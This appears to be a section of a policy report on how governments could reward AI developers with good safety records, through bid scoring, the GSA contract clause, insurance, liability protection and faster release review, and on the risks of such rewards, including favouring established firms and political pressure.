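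Removing duplicate checks would be a safer reward. Under the same plan, a developer that complied with a federal rule would also satisfy a state rule on the same conduct, if the federal rule was at least as protective. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that Congress could override state AI laws before the evaluation methods and certified assessors meant to replace them are in place.

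### An advantage in winning contracts

On May 11, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) asked President Trump to require large AI developers to pass a safety review before they could win federal contracts. Developers would submit their models for testing before release, at least for hacking and for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The review would cover developers that had spent $100 million on training frontier models in the past year or had $500 million in yearly AI revenue. The testing would draw on the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already reviews some models under voluntary agreements, as Reuters' *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* (2026) noted.

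This is more a condition of entry than a reward. It would keep untested models out of government, but a developer would gain nothing by exceeding the minimum and could lose all its new federal business over one incorrect failing result. The executive order that Trump signed three weeks later made the government's review voluntary.

A small advantage in the bid score would suit a rough measure better. Suppose safety counts for 10 percent of the score and price for 90 percent, in a formula like the Italian utility Acea's. On a $4 million contract, a developer with a safety index of 0.9 could then charge about $89,000 more than a rival with 0.7 and still win (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ 0.9 × $4 million). If the index was wrong, the government would have overpaid by about 2 percent.

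#### The new federal contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) has written a standard clause for AI contracts. The first version, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have forbidden the AI to refuse tasks because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *GSA's New AI Clause* that this was aimed at safety filters and limits on use, and that suppliers often add refusals where their models can't answer reliably. A developer could therefore have breached its contract by adding safeguards that a safety record might count in its favor.

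GSA dropped both terms in June after companies objected, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). GSA issued the final text in late September as a class deviation. The clause took effect on October 19, and GSA planned to add it to its catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts in November, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026). A formal rulemaking with public comment still has to follow.

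The clause mainly protects government data and doesn't give bidders credit for safety, but it could improve the record. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final text requires a supplier to tell the government within seven days about a change that materially weakens a model's safeguards. The government may also run its own automated safety tests. Officials grade contractors against their contracts, so they could now mark a supplier down in CPARS for a late warning.

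### Cheaper insurance

Nuclear operators already pay insurance premiums that depend partly on their safety grades, and a few companies are trying something similar for AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, combines a safety standard for AI agents with audits and insurance. Other insurers doubt they can price the risk. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has drafted policy terms that exclude claims arising from AI.

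An insurer has a better reason than a government to avoid rewarding a careless company, because the insurer loses its own money if it gives a discount by mistake. But it cares only about losses it has agreed to cover. Suppose a policy pays at most $500 million, and a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $50 billion in damage. The insurer expects to pay $5 million a year, while the expected damage is $500 million. If the developer halves the risk, its premium might fall by $2.5 million, although the expected damage falls by $250 million. Insurance can therefore reward a developer for preventing ordinary losses, but it gives the developer little reason to prevent a catastrophe.

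### Protection from lawsuits

Several proposals would give verified companies some legal protection if their AI hurts someone. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that an earlier version of one of the California laws would have done so but stalled in 2025. Fathom regards such protection as an optional incentive that gives companies legal certainty. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo has proposed a larger reward. His plan would have the federal testing centre identify models that meet the industry's best safety practices, and would shield their developers from state liability law.

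The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* has the most detailed terms. The state's attorney general would license verifiers for particular risks. If a verified system injured someone through one of those risks, a court would presume that the company was not liable. The victim could overcome the presumption only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than civil cases normally require. The bill went to a committee in February 2026, the last action BillTrack50 lists.

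The Ohio bill also shows how a penalty can be too large for the evidence behind it. The attorney general would have to revoke a verifier's licence if a system it had verified caused a material harm of the kind the verifier was supposed to prevent, unless the public interest called for giving the verifier a chance to fix the problem. Suppose a competent verifier has approved 20 systems, each with an independent 5 percent chance of causing such a harm in a year. It would have a 64 percent chance of facing revocation within a year (1 − 0.95²⁰). The verifier would therefore have a strong reason to argue that any harm wasn't material or that the system didn't cause it.

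Americans for Responsible Innovation rejects any such protection. Under its August plan, a developer that passes an examination gains neither immunity nor a presumption in its favour. This is the better rule for now. If the verifier is right 80 percent of the time and most developers are careless, more than a third of the protected companies would be careless, and the people they injured would bear the losses. A milder reward would let a company show its verification to a jury as evidence of care, without changing what the victim has to prove.

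### Faster permission to release

The United States has no formal licence for frontier models, but it has a review that the government could shorten as a reward. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2 (Mintz, *AI Washington Report*, 2026), developers may give the government access to a model with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order explicitly creates no mandatory licence (DLA Piper, 2026), but Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) warned that companies might come to treat the review as compulsory. By August, Americans for Responsible Innovation was reporting that the administration regularly prevented releases on unspecified criteria.

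A faster review could be worth more to a developer than any contract. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, cutting its review from 30 days to 10 would be worth up to $200 million. The shorter review would also leave less time to find a dangerous flaw.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried a similar idea for medical software. In 2017 it chose nine companies, including Apple and Samsung, for a pilot in which a developer with a proven culture of quality might have its products reviewed faster or, in some cases, not at all. Senators including Elizabeth Warren questioned whether the FDA had the legal authority to do this and whether patients would be safe. When the pilot ended in 2022, the FDA concluded that it would need a new law to run such a scheme.

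### Would good conduct last when the stakes rise?

A developer may behave well with today's models because doing so costs little. A 30-day delay to a model that would earn $1 million a day costs at most $30 million. If a much stronger model would later earn $50 million a day, the same delay would cost up to $1.5 billion.

A good record can offset a temptation only if the record is worth more to the developer. Suppose the record brings a developer $100 million a year, and the developer values each year's income at 80 percent of the previous year's. Its future rewards are then worth $400 million today (100 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2). A developer that considered only money would accept the $30 million delay to protect its record but not the $1.5 billion one. A patient and unscrupulous company might behave well for years to earn trust that it could later exploit. Leading developers have already given grounds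 for this worry by weakening their pledges to pause as competition grew.

Past conduct still provides evidence of skill. A company that detects break-ins quickly and keeps its test environments isolated will probably still know how to do both next year, although a stronger model may be harder to contain. Evidence of willingness to behave well is scarcer. It comes mainly from occasions when good conduct went against the company's interests, such as when it delayed a profitable release or disclosed an embarrassing incident that nobody else had found. A record could note how much the company gave up each time, but companies would exaggerate this, and each developer may have only one or two such occasions.

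A reward large enough to match the temptation would do more harm when it went to the wrong developer. A government should instead check the most capable models directly, however good the developer's record is. A good record should therefore not earn a shorter review for any model much stronger than the developer's earlier ones.

### Letting records fade and taking rewards back

Old evidence should count for less, since it comes from weaker models and perhaps from different managers. Suppose a developer scored 90 in each of three years and then 50 this year. A plain average gives it 80. If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the score is 69, and the developer would immediately lose a reward that required 75. But this weighting also increases the random error in the score by about 23 percent, because the four years now carry only as much information as about 2.6 equally weighted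 ones.

The government also has to be able to take the reward back, and some rewards are easier to reverse than others.

| Reward | How a government could end it | What it could not undo |
|---|---|---|
| Public recognition | Remove the company from the list | Sales the company made while on it |
| Fewer inspections | Resume them | Evidence it missed in the meantime |
| Advantage in bids | Use the new score in the next competition | Contracts it has already signed |
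| Cheaper insurance | The insurer raises the premium at renewal | Discounts the company has already had |
| Protection from lawsuits | Withdraw it for later injuries | Weaker claims for earlier victims |
| Faster release | Require a full review of the next model | Copies of a model that anyone could download |

A government can correct a mistake in a bid score within months, but it may never be able to undo the early release of a dangerous model whose weights are public.

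### Do records favour established firms?

A newcomer has no record and may have no compliance department, so large companies could use a safety score to keep it out. Neutral treatment, which gives a newcomer the average safety index, reduces this problem. If the average is 0.8, an established rival with 0.9 can charge only about $44,000 more on the $4 million contract. About a dozen audits would give the newcomer its own score within a year. Charging developers for audits in proportion to their revenue would keep the cost from falling hardest on small firms.

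If companies without a safety record are treated neutrally, a company with a bad record could escape it by moving its models to a new subsidiary and asking for the average score. Americans for Responsible Innovation's May letter addresses a similar tactic by counting affiliated companies together when deciding which developers to review. A safety record should also count affiliates together, and it should follow the models and their managers to any new company.

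A neutral policy should give newcomers only some of what an average company gets. A newcomer can receive an average score in a bid because the possible loss is small, but it should go through the full review before releasing a dangerous model.

### Could a government reward obedience and call it safety?

Governments already use contracts to influence AI developers. *US relationship with frontier AI developers takes the spotlight* (Whitford, 2026) described federal contracts as the Trump administration's means of pressuring them. The Pentagon went further and excluded Anthropic over two restrictions on the use of its model.

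The GSA clause leaves room for similar pressure. Its final version no longer contains most of the rules on "unbiased AI principles", but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and may suspend a model at any time. In *‘Hallelujah’*, Will (2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who supports testing for bias but doesn't know what ideological content means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought an agency could still try to coerce a supplier, though less easily than under the earlier drafts.

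Secrecy makes such pressure harder to detect. Under the executive order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models need review. The tests are classified for good reason, since published tests could teach attackers what to look for and let developers train their models to pass. But *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump’s New AI Executive Order*, a Tech Policy Press article, warns that classified review also makes it easier for the administration to intervene in companies. If a favoured developer got its model approved in 10 days and a critic of the government waited 30, outsiders could not tell whether safety explained the difference.

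Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay secret but the rule for deciding which models need review is public. A safety record could work the same way, with public criteria and weights but secret test questions.

The record keeper should also be separate from any agency that buys AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that reviewers step aside when their agency is in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. This rule is a useful minimum, but the reviewer's replacement may answer to the same president. In the Ohio bill, too much depends on the attorney general, a single elected politician.

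GAO is a better model for the United States. It works for Congress, and its head serves a single 15-year term and is hard to remove. A record keeper with similar protection could still make mistakes, but an agency in a dispute with a company could not easily pressure it to change that company's score.
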